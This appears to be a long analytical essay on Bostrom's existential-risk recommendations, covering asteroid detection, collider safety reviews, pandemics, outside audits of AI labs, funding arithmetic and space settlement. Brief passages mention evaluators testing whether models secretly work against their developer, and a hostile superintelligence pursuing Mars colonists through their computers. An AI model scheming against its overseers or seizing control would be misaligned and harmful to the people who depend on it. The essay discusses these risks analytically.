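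The next survey telescope is NASA's NEO Surveyor, which should launch in September 2027 and search for at least five years. It will detect the heat of asteroids instead of the sunlight they reflect, so it can find very dark ones and look much closer to the Sun. The meteor that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 came from that direction, and no observatory detected it beforehand. Budget cuts delayed the telescope, and NASA (2026) was still preparing its sunshade in October. Even with the telescope, astronomers may not find 90% of the asteroids over 140 metres until the late 2030s. Most of these could devastate a region but not end humanity, so finding the rest is largely ordinary disaster prevention.

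### Who reviewed the colliders?

Bostrom mentioned speculation that a particle accelerator might create a small black hole or "strangelets", a hypothetical form of nuclear matter, and that either might consume the planet. A physics experiment might also trigger a change in the vacuum that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. He said all this seemed impossible on the best current theories, but that physicists run experiments because they don't know what will happen. He was more concerned about dangers nobody had thought of.

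Two laboratories did review such dangers in advance. Brookhaven National Laboratory asked a group of physicists to examine its new collider in 1999. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published reviews of its Large Hadron Collider in 2003 and 2008. Four of the five people who wrote the second review worked at CERN. A panel of outside scientists from CERN's advisory committee then checked their work.

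The reviewers' main argument was that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars for billions of years, often with more energy than any collider can reach. If such collisions were deadly, those bodies would not still be here. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered much of this objection by looking at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop a fast black hole, and very old examples of both still exist.

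The case for safety was therefore strong, and it had improved because people looked for flaws in it. But Bostrom had complained in 2002 that reviews were ad hoc and often relied on the integrity of researchers with "a personal stake" in the experiment. CERN's review was competent and public, but CERN had commissioned it, and most of the people who wrote it would have lost a great deal if they had found a reason to stop.

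Bostrom proposed a public watchdog with the authority to commission advance reviews of experiments, but nobody created one. The courts did not take on this role either. In 2008 a federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a lawsuit against the Large Hadron Collider for lack of jurisdiction.

From 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services conducted pre-funding reviews of experiments that seemed likely to make a dangerous pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The reviewers did not run the laboratories, and they could act before the work began. However, they saw only projects referred by the department's own funding agencies, and they did not review privately funded research.

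### When the safety argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out a difficulty that even an honest reviewer faces. When physicists calculate that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion, the figure holds only if their argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

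Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that the physicists' argument contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is one in 10,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in ten million, a hundred times the one in a billion that the physicists calculated. Nearly all of the danger therefore comes from the chance that they made a mistake. With eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from eight to about 800.

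Experts do make such mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, added to the explosion.

The weak point in the calculation is the figure of one in 10,000, which I made up for the example and which would be a guess in any real case. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so a mistake in the physicists' reasoning about black holes wouldn't mean that the collider would produce them. Anyone who picks a high enough number can make almost any new experiment look too dangerous. The formula is more useful as advice on how to review an experiment than as a reason to ban it.

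Its most useful advice is to get a second argument. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The extra risk then drops to one in ten billion, which leaves the total close to the physicists' original figure. But if the second team shares the first team's assumptions, its argument might have a one in ten chance of being flawed whenever the first one is. The extra risk would then be one in a hundred million, ten times the physicists' figure. Reviewers from the same laboratory are rather likely to share assumptions, even if they are honest.

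### Epidemics before and after COVID-19

For pandemics, Bostrom listed epidemiological monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes, rehearsals of emergency quarantine, civil defence and counter-terrorism. He thought these measures probably deserved a larger share of defence budgets even if existential risk did not matter.

COVID-19 supported Bostrom's point about cost. In 2022 the International Monetary Fund expected the pandemic to cost the world economy about $12.5 trillion by the end of 2024. If a pandemic this costly happens once every 50 years, the average loss is $250 billion a year, and a programme that prevented a tenth of that loss would be worth $25 billion a year.

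Countries that seemed to have followed the list did not always do well against Covid-19. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain as the world's two best-prepared countries, and both then suffered badly. The United States had used up much of its mask stockpile in the 2009 flu pandemic and never properly replaced it. Britain's 2016 rehearsal was for a flu pandemic, and officials planned more for coping with the sick than for stopping the spread.

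The first COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, far sooner than could reasonably have been expected, and research done before the pandemic helped make this possible. Vaccines are the sort of protective technology Bostrom wanted to speed up.

Governments have since strengthened some of these measures and neglected others. Many countries now test sewage for viruses, and Britain held a much larger rehearsal in 2025. In May of that year, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a pandemic agreement, but left the hard question of how to share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines to a later annex. Amended international health rules took effect in September. The United States, however, cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type that had been developed so quickly, in August 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

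None of this was designed for the worst case in Bostrom's paper, an engineered virus that combines long latency with high mortality. If infections doubled every three days and symptoms took 30 days to appear, there would be about 1,000 infected people for each one who was ill by the time the first patients reached hospital, so doctors' reports would come much too late. Sewage tests could give an earlier warning, but only if laboratories looked for unfamiliar genetic material as well as known viruses. As Bostrom says, measures against ordinary epidemics would help with an engineered one, but probably not enough.

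### Outside review of AI

Bostrom's complaint about physicists applies at least as well to AI companies. The people who best understand a frontier training run usually work for the company that wants it to go ahead, and many own shares in it. Under OpenAI's proposed safety cases, developers would argue in advance that a run is safe, so someone with no stake in the outcome needs to check the argument.

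Government institutes come closest to being a public watchdog. In 2024 OpenAI offered the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Government testers have no financial stake in the result, but a government that wants its companies to win an AI race is not neutral. The access also depended on OpenAI's consent, whereas Bostrom wanted a body with its own authority.

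The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would see much more. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR staff got office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

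METR has shown that it will publish awkward findings. In November, in a separate study, it concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's chief executive had been calling for a slower pace, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the response of Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, who agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check. He had a decent reason for the redactions, since the details might help others go faster, but they also prevent outsiders from finding flaws in the redacted parts of the argument.

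Anthropic's other arrangements do worse by Bostrom's standard. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, a consulting firm and the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is paid by Anthropic and already runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself says evaluators need independence, including financial independence, and Accenture seems not to meet that requirement.

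On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and a longer account by Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | To publish what employees say, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
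| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It has six weeks, and cannot publish results about internal models |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is useful work by capable people, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Sam Altman had promised. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI also chooses which of its staff Apollo can speak to. Apollo does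 have one valuable protection, since OpenAI cannot demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but less so for a judgement that a model is unsafe, which the public may need most while the problem remains.

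Good access is of limited use without enough time. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and Mother Jones quotes one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident. Such analysis is a weak basis for a safety argument, particularly if the agents share faults with the systems under investigation.

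Bostrom also wanted experiments to be reviewed before they began. Most of the embedded assessments study models that the companies have already trained or are training. An assessor who finds a flaw during training may still be in time, whereas a physicist who finds one after a collider starts may be too late. But the published terms don't give any assessor the power to stop a training run, and the company decides how to respond.

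Illinois's audit law deals with one weakness of these voluntary promises, which is that companies can drop them. But a legal requirement does not make an auditor independent if the company still chooses and pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire environmental auditors, the auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

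AI companies could pay into a similar pool and let a public body assign the evaluators. So few organisations can do the work that the assignment could not be very random, but the companies would no longer pick their own evaluators.

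## Funding neglected research on existential risk

Reviewers can judge a dangerous experiment only by what researchers already know, and in 2002 hardly anyone studied existential risk as a subject in its own right. Bostrom's first recommendation therefore called, in part, for much more research. Like other global public goods, such research tends to get too little money.

### The case in 2002

In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Bostrom writes that a million dollars would make "a vast difference" to the amount of research on existential risks but would be "like a drop in the ocean" if spent on world peace. He considers peace an obviously worthy goal, but he prefers to fund the research because so few people were already paying for it.

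Bostrom (2006) complained in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, a short article for the World Economic Forum, that humanity had not invested "even a few million dollars" in thinking about how to ensure its own survival. He can't have been counting all the work on particular dangers, since the article mentions NASA's asteroid survey, which cost far more.

Bostrom later supported his remark about the dung fly with a chart in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). It compared the number of papers on various topics in Scopus, a database of academic literature, in August 2012, and showed fewer on human extinction than on dung beetles or snowboarding. Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* called his complaint "amusingly wrong-headed", on the grounds that somebody will make a life's work of any topic. This is a fair defence of beetle research, but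 it doesn't explain why so few people studied extinction. Bostrom's explanation is that the biggest risks cut across disciplines, don't suit standard scientific methods and are unpleasant to think about.

*Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?* (2019) repeated the exercise with Google Scholar, for work published since 2018:

| Search terms | Results |
|---|---|
| Dung beetle(s) | 1,830 |
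| Human extinction | 449 |
| Human extinction, existential risk or global catastrophic risk | 940 |
| The same, plus asteroid detection, supervolcanoes and some gamma-ray burst papers | 1,180 |

Excluding entries that were only citations reduced the number of results for beetles to 1,080. That was briefly fewer than the longest search for risks had returned, but many of the results for risks turned out to be unrelated physics papers.

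Such counts also miss relevant research that doesn't mention extinction, which is a more serious defect than the choice of words. A study of pandemic influenza, for example, may help prevent extinction without mentioning it, and Bostrom says in a note that a great deal of academic work bears on individual existential risks. The counts are good evidence that few scholars studied extinction as such, but they don't reliably measure how much the world was doing to prevent it.

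### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The reasoning in Bostrom's footnote later became a standard test in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky first developed the test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. The test's criteria are how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how easily people can make progress on it) and how neglected it is.

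In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, turned the three questions into quantities:

importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the middle terms and leaves the good done per extra dollar. The third factor captures the point of the footnote. An extra million dollars doubles the resources of a field that has a million, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that has a billion. All three factors matter, though. An extra dollar spent on stopping the Sun from burning out would be wasted, even though nobody spends anything on it now.

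To compare fields of different sizes, people also need to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, proposed that if a field contains many different problems, its benefits B tend to grow with the logarithm of its resources R:

B = k ln R + c, so the next dollar adds k/R

Additional research funding tends to do less good as a field grows, because researchers tend to solve the cheapest and most rewarding problems first. If each doubling of funding produces the same amount of progress, an extra dollar does a hundredth as much good in a field with $100 million as it did when the field had $1 million.

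As evidence, Cotton-Barratt notes that drug approvals in the United States have increased roughly in a straight line while the resources behind them have grown exponentially, as would happen with logarithmic returns. But he calls the law a first approximation and expects returns to be higher than it implies in very young fields and lower in very old ones. He cites research that found returns closer to the square root of resources in young fields. In that case, an extra dollar in a field with $100 million would do a tenth as much as in a field with $1 million, which makes neglect a much weaker reason to give.

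Some problems also need a large sum before anyone can make progress. When Covid-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but a million dollars would not have been enough to get one to billions of people. Existential risk research in 2002 was better suited to small grants, because a million dollars could pay several scholars to work out the main questions.

### The price of a life

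Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, made an early attempt to estimate the value of such work. His example was a hypothetical programme to detect every near-Earth asteroid over the following century and deflect any that threatened the Earth. He treated preventing extinction as worth as much as all future human lives, so even a very improbable disaster could be worth spending a large sum to prevent.

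Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, replaced the hypothetical programme with the money governments had actually spent on detection, about $600 million. His formula is

cost per life saved = cost / (P × D × A)

where P is the chance of an impact in the next century, D the number of deaths it would cause and A the chance that early detection would prevent them. For asteroids between 1 and 10 km wide, he puts P at one in 5,000 and D at 1.9 billion. He sets A at one in 20, which is only a placeholder. The result is about $31,600 per life.

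The chance of an impact by an asteroid over 10 km wide is about one in 1.5 million, and Newberry assumes that an impact would have a 1% chance of ending humanity. If people never leave the Earth, he expects about 10¹⁴ future lives, and detecting these asteroids would cost $18,000 per life saved. That is far less than the $9 million or so at which government programmes often value a life, but the best charities can save one for about $3,500. If people settle the solar system, he expects about 10²⁷ lives, and each dollar would save around 500 million of them. Whether asteroid detection saves more lives per dollar than the best charities therefore depends on a guess about space settlement.

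Newberry's figures also show that saving a life costs more once a problem is no longer neglected. He estimates that finding the remaining asteroids over 1 km wide might cost $1.2 billion, or $75,000 per life saved. That estimate omits the one-in-20 factor he applied to past work. Including it raises the cost to about $1.5 million per life, 48 times the figure for past work. The cost is higher because astronomers have already removed most of the risk.

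### How maxipok turns neglect into priority

Bostrom's sixth recommendation, maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasts it with maximin, a rule for choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. No action rules out extinction, because a vacuum collapse that began in a distant galaxy could reach us at any moment. Someone following maximin would therefore plan as if extinction were imminent. Maxipok avoids this by comparing how much each action changes the probability of an okay outcome.

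Combined with diminishing returns, the rule favours neglected problems. Suppose a well-known risk receives $1 billion a year and an obscure one receives $10 million. Doubling the funding would cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point for the well-known risk and by a tenth of a point for the obscure one. With logarithmic returns, an extra million dollars would cut the first risk by 0.0014 points and the second by 0.014. The extra money should therefore go to the obscure risk, even though doubling the funding would reduce the well-known risk by ten times as much.

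Bostrom expects donors to favor other causes, because existential risks don't yet cause anyone to suffer and people get little emotional reward from reducing them. He wants the public to give more credit to people who work on global safety. Otherwise, he thinks, donors will waste their generosity on "feel-good projects".

The 2013 paper argues for maxipok with some enormous numbers. If the Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth

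10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million. With minds running on computers throughout the accessible universe, Bostrom gets at least 10⁵² lives. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right and considers a reduction of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. He values this at a hundred billion times a billion lives, but his own figures give 10³⁰ lives, which is ten billion times more. The slip makes no difference to his conclusion. That is a reason for unease, because an argument that can absorb an error of that size can also absorb a great many mistakes about which projects work.

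### Does the future last long enough?

The philosopher David Thorstad has made the most precise objection to these sums, which is that they assume a very long future while also assuming that the present is very dangerous. Suppose that each century is worth v if humanity survives it, and that every century carries the same risk r of disaster. The value of getting through this century, including everything that might follow, is

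v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of survival by f × r. The benefit is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century whether the risk is 1% or 50%, and eliminating it is worth one century. This is because a higher risk gives people more to prevent but also leaves them a shorter future to save. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity would have only about one chance in 70,000 of lasting another 5,000 years, let alone a billion.

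The usual reply is that the risk will fall once humanity gets through what Aschenbrenner called the "time of perils". If the risk is 20% this century and one in 10,000 in every later century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth about 100 centuries. If the risk stays at 20%, the same reduction is worth a twentieth of a century. The case for astronomical value therefore depends on evidence that later centuries will be thousands of times safer, and hopes about superintelligence or space settlement are not strong evidence. Still, a twentieth of a century is five years, which for eight billion people is 40 billion years of life. Thorstad's result leaves existential risk as one important cause among several, which justifies a good deal of research but does not make maxipok override everything else.

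Another way to avoid the astronomical numbers is to leave future people out. Beckstead, Singer and Wage, who argue for preventing extinction, acknowledge that some people deny that bringing anyone into existence can be a benefit. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* counts only the 7.6 billion people alive when it was written. If they all died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total. If a billion dollars lowered the chance of this by one in 10,000, it would save an expected 24.7 million years of life at about $40 each, or roughly $1,300 per person saved, which is less than Newberry's figure for the best charities. So one can argue for the spending without counting future generations, but only if the money reduces the risk by that much, which nobody can measure.

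### Is an okay outcome good enough?

William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, and Guive Assadi have criticised maxipok for a different reason. The rule divides futures into disasters and okay outcomes but doesn't distinguish among the okay ones. If those differ greatly in value and people can influence which one occurs, following maxipok could leave most of the possible value unrealised.

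Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, but would on average achieve only 20% of what was possible if it did. Raising the chance of survival to 81% adds 0.2% of the best possible value. Raising the average quality of the surviving futures from 20% to 21% adds 0.8%, four times as much. Someone following maxipok would choose to raise the chance of survival.

Bostrom has two partial answers. He counts an irreparably bad future as an existential disaster, so maxipok already covers the worst cases. He also argues in 2013 that people don't yet know which futures are best, so they should keep their options open and leave the choice to wiser descendants. This is persuasive if later generations will be free to choose. But a government or company that gained lasting control through AI could lock in the world's institutions this century, and its successors might never reconsider them.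 Maxipok gives no reason to prefer a decent settlement to a mediocre one if both count as okay.

The rule could also do harm by encouraging exaggerated fears. In 2013 Bostrom warned that governments might use speculative risks to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or restrictions on civil liberties, and that this could increase existential risk overall. By his own arithmetic, with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a project that accidentally raises the risk by a millionth of a percentage point does as much damage as killing a hundred million people. This is a reason to do careful research before taking ambitious action, which was roughly his first recommendation.

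### The money and the people

The field grew. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024, after the university's philosophy faculty had for several years stopped it from hiring or raising money. Donors had been willing to keep funding it, so the neglect argument, which is based on money being scarce, does not explain its closure.

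Most of the growth has been in AI safety. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts the equivalent of full-time workers:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Other work, such as policy | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* acknowledges that it missed some organisations, so its totals are probably too low. If each worker costs $300,000 a year, 1,100 workers cost $330 million, about 37 times the 2017 figure. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar now does about a thirty-seventh as much good as it did in 2017, unless the problem has become more important or easier to work on. If returns follow a square root, it does about a sixth as much.

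Nobody outside the funders knows exactly how much they give. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated in November, describes many of its numbers as best guesses and warns that it may count some money twice because funders give to one another. The largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reportedly gave about $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, but the bulletin has no total for its unpublished AI safety grants. The much smaller Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million that year, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), with 86% going to AI and 7%, or about $2.4 million, to biological risks.

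In 2013 Bostrom feared that new money would go to minor risks that established disciplines already knew how to study. At this fund, nearly all the money went instead to a subject he considered one of the gravest risks. A donor who applies the neglectedness test today might reasonably look harder at engineered pandemics, or at the kind of general research the Oxford institute used to do.

Spending on AI safety still looks tiny beside spending on AI. Corporate investment in AI was about $252 billion in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Even if Coefficient Giving had spent its whole $1 billion on AI safety, that would have been only 0.4% as much. This comparison leaves out most of AI companies' own spending on safety, some of which also makes their products more capable.

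In Cotton-Barratt's formula, neglectedness depends on how much money a field already has, not on that ratio, and by this standard AI safety is far less neglected than in 2002 or 2017. The ratio still matters because, if safeguards have to arrive before dangerous capabilities, safety research can grow quickly and still fall further behind. AI safety is therefore still neglected relative to the technology it is supposed to make safe, but a small grant no longer transforms the field as it might have in 2002.

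### Dependence on a few donors

Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer behind Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If one donor provides 60% of a field's income and halves his giving, the field loses 30% of its income, however good its work is. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 had a similar effect. FTX's charitable Future Fund had promised well over $100 million in less than a year, much of it for work on existential risks, and many organisations lost grants they were counting on.

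Small funds can be fragile too. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* describes one that began in 2017 and makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. The fund is in a transitional period, and applicants may have to wait. A researcher with no employer can't easily wait six months for an answer, whereas a large AI company can offer a salary straight away.

This concentration also narrows what people study. A researcher with an unpopular idea may have only two or three places to apply, and the staff at those places often know one another and read the same arguments. Two of the donors have also invested in the AI company Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Both men gave to AI safety long before that, so their investments don't prove bad faith, but a critic of Anthropic might hesitate to ask them for money.

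Researchers inside AI companies have better access to models and computing power, but their employers decide which projects continue and what they may publish. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute don't depend on a donor's fortune or a company's revenue. Taxpayers share the cost of these bodies, which is closer to what the theory of public goods recommends, but a new government can cut their budgets.

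## Space settlement as a hedge against extinction

Money for reducing existential risk could also go towards settling other planets, so that a disaster on Earth would not kill everyone. In his 2002 paper, which people often credit with this idea, Bostrom worried instead that people might race to settle space.

### The colonisation race

The concern comes from a 1998 paper by the economist Robin Hanson. Like Bostrom's "hobbyists", groups that keep some resources for art or play would fall behind those that put everything into launching more probes. Suppose two civilisations each begin with one star. One puts everything into expansion and grows by 10% every thousand years, while the other keeps a tenth of its resources for other things and grows by 9%. By the time the faster one has settled 100 billion stars, roughly as many as there are in the Milky Way, the slower one will have about nine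 billion. If they want the same stars, the slower one may have far fewer than that.

Bostrom describes the result as burning up the "cosmic commons". He counts it as a whimper, because the universe would be full of activity but contain almost nothing people value. He thinks such a race might be impossible to stop once it began, so people may have to prevent it from starting.

The warning is a reason to agree on rules before anyone expands much beyond a modest colony. It is no objection to the colony itself, because a single town on Mars would hardly cause the danger it describes.

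### Astronomical waste

In 2003 Bostrom argued that the value of the future depends largely on settling space, and he called the loss from delay "astronomical waste". The local supercluster of galaxies contains around 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every century of delay in settling them would lose about 10²³ lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If minds could run on computers, he put the loss at about 10³⁸ lives a century.

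Bostrom concludes that people who want to maximise the number of good lives should put safety before speed, because extinction would lose the whole future and delay only part of it. If a settled future would last a billion years, lowering extinction risk by one percentage point saves an expected ten million years, so it is worth a delay of up to that length. This result does not depend on how many lives are lost per century of delay, for which published estimates go as high as 10⁴⁶.

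In this argument, space settlement is part of what humanity would lose by going extinct, rather than a safeguard against extinction. Hurrying to establish a colony is worthwhile only if the colony would itself make extinction less likely, as others had already argued it would.

### The people who argued for the hedge

Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*, gave the idea an unusual statistical basis. Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton, assumed that people alive today are not seeing humanity at a special moment in its history. There is then a 95% chance that the present falls within the middle 95% of the species' lifetime, which gives

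past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

*Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, so it should last for between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Human spaceflight was only 32 years old in 1993, and by the same formula it had between ten months and 1,248 years left. Gott feared that people would lose interest in space travel and stop paying for it long before they needed it. In *New Scientist*, he urged them to begin colonising "very soon".

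In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) tested the formula on the 313 heads of state and government in power on the day his 1993 paper appeared. It was right in 295 of the 312 cases he counted as settled, almost exactly the predicted 95%. This is good evidence that the formula works for a random sample of political careers. But the top of each predicted range is 1,521 times the bottom, and the formula uses no knowledge of actual dangers, so it can't show whether a colony would survive them.

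The philosopher John Leslie used a related idea, the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If humanity filled the galaxy, anyone alive now would be among a tiny fraction born near the start. If it died out soon, about a tenth of all humans would be alive today, so our position would be fairly ordinary. Leslie (1996) says in *The end is nigh* that this reasoning led him to raise his estimate of the risk of extinction within 500 years from about 5% to 40%. He thought people should make galactic settlement as likely as possible.

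The doomsday argument is an awkward reason to recommend settlement, because it is also evidence that settlement will fail. Gott accepted this and wrote that the odds were against colonising the galaxy. In 2002 Bostrom thought the argument did not apply to humanity, because some of its conditions were not met.

The physicist Stephen Hawking made the case to a much larger public. *An Alliance to Rescue Civilization* (Burrows, 2001) quotes him as doubting in September 2000 that humanity would last another thousand years unless it spread into space. His concern then was the greenhouse effect. By October 2001 he was more worried about an engineered virus, because a small laboratory could make one while nuclear weapons need large facilities (*Humans are done for, says Hawking*, Mail & Guardian, 2001). The interview appeared during the anthrax attacks in the United States. The Reuters report, which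 Molloy forwarded to an online mailing list the same day (*Humans doomed without space colonies, says Hawking*, 2001), included Hawking's remark about "too many accidents that can befall life on a single planet".

The space writer William Burrows and the chemist Robert Shapiro wanted a more limited kind of insurance. Their Alliance to Rescue Civilization grew out of an essay they wrote in 1999, according to The Independent. They proposed to copy the world's art, literature, science and DNA, and keep the copies with a permanent colony on the Moon, on Mars or in orbit. The colonists would help rebuild the Earth after a disaster. Burrows also hoped the plan would give the space programme a purpose the public could support, since interest had faded after the Moon landings. People who already wanted to go to Mars had a reason to overrate the insurance argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

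By 2007 the alliance had become part of the Lifeboat Foundation (Centauri Dreams, *Darwin and Luna*, 2007). *A lunar backup record of humanity* (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, 2022) revived the idea, arguing that advances in laser communications and data storage had made such a record possible. A backup would be most useful after a collapse that left survivors to read it. Bostrom observed in 2002 that civilisation might recover more easily if plenty of information about its technology remained.

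Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX in 2002, has since become the best-known advocate of settling space as a hedge against extinction. He argues that a disaster will eventually destroy any civilisation confined to one planet, and he wants a city on Mars that could survive if supply ships stopped coming.

### The insurance arithmetic

Gott called colonies a "life insurance policy" and thought that even one might double humanity's long-term chances. This is right if the two planets face separate dangers and each is very likely to perish eventually. If each has a 1% chance of lasting for some immense time, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. But some dangers would reach both planets at once. Let s be the risk of a disaster that reaches every settlement, ℓ the risk of one that destroys a single settlement, and n the number of self-sufficient settlements, including the Earth.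 The chance of extinction is

1 − (1 − s) × (1 − ℓⁿ)

The table compares two worlds that start with the same total risk.

| Self-sufficient settlements | 2% local risk, 8% shared risk | 8% local risk, 2% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the Earth alone) | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 2.1% |

A second settlement removes nearly three quarters of the danger if most of it is local, but less than a fifth if most of it is shared between settlements. In the shared case, a third settlement adds almost nothing. People on Earth could then achieve as much without a second settlement by cutting the shared risk from 8% to about 6.2%.

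Natural disasters add very little to either column. Gott gives the average lifetime of a mammal species as two million years, which implies an extinction risk of about one in 20,000 per century. A local risk as high as 2% would have to come almost entirely from human causes.

### Which dangers would reach Mars?

The dangers in Bostrom's 2002 list divide roughly like this, supposing that a colony on Mars could survive without the Earth:

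| The colony would probably survive | It depends | The colony would probably not survive |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | Engineered virus | Badly programmed superintelligence |
| Nuclear war on Earth | Self-replicating nanomachines | Takeover by an enhanced upload |
| Natural epidemic | War between states with nanotechnology | Collapse of the vacuum |
| Runaway global warming | Repressive world government | Shutdown of a simulation we live in |
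| Exhaustion of the Earth's resources | | Hostile aliens |
| A black hole or strangelets from a physics experiment | | |

Distance gives some protection against the virus Hawking warned about, because the voyage to Mars takes about eight months and most infections would become apparent on the way. Distance gives much less protection against someone who wants to kill everybody and sends the virus to both planets. Similarly, a swarm of nanomachines that escaped by accident would probably stay on Earth, but armies at war might carry nanomachines to wherever the enemy lived.

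A hostile superintelligence is usually thought to threaten every settlement, because it could follow people. The machine in Bostrom's example uses up the whole solar system, including Mars. Even a system whose goal required fewer resources might act against the colonists first, because they could build a rival superintelligence. It might not need a spacecraft, since the colonists would depend on computers for their air and a radio signal could reach those computers in at most 22 minutes. *Vanity Fair* reported in 2017 that Musk had described Mars to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, as a refuge in case AI turned on humanity. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people there.

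Some AI disasters might be confined to Earth. For example, an AI system could help terrorists make a virus, or destroy itself along with the civilisation that ran it. Colonists travelling fast enough towards very distant galaxies might also become permanently unreachable, because the expansion of the universe would carry them away from any pursuer. The technology for this doesn't exist yet and would probably arrive long after superintelligence.

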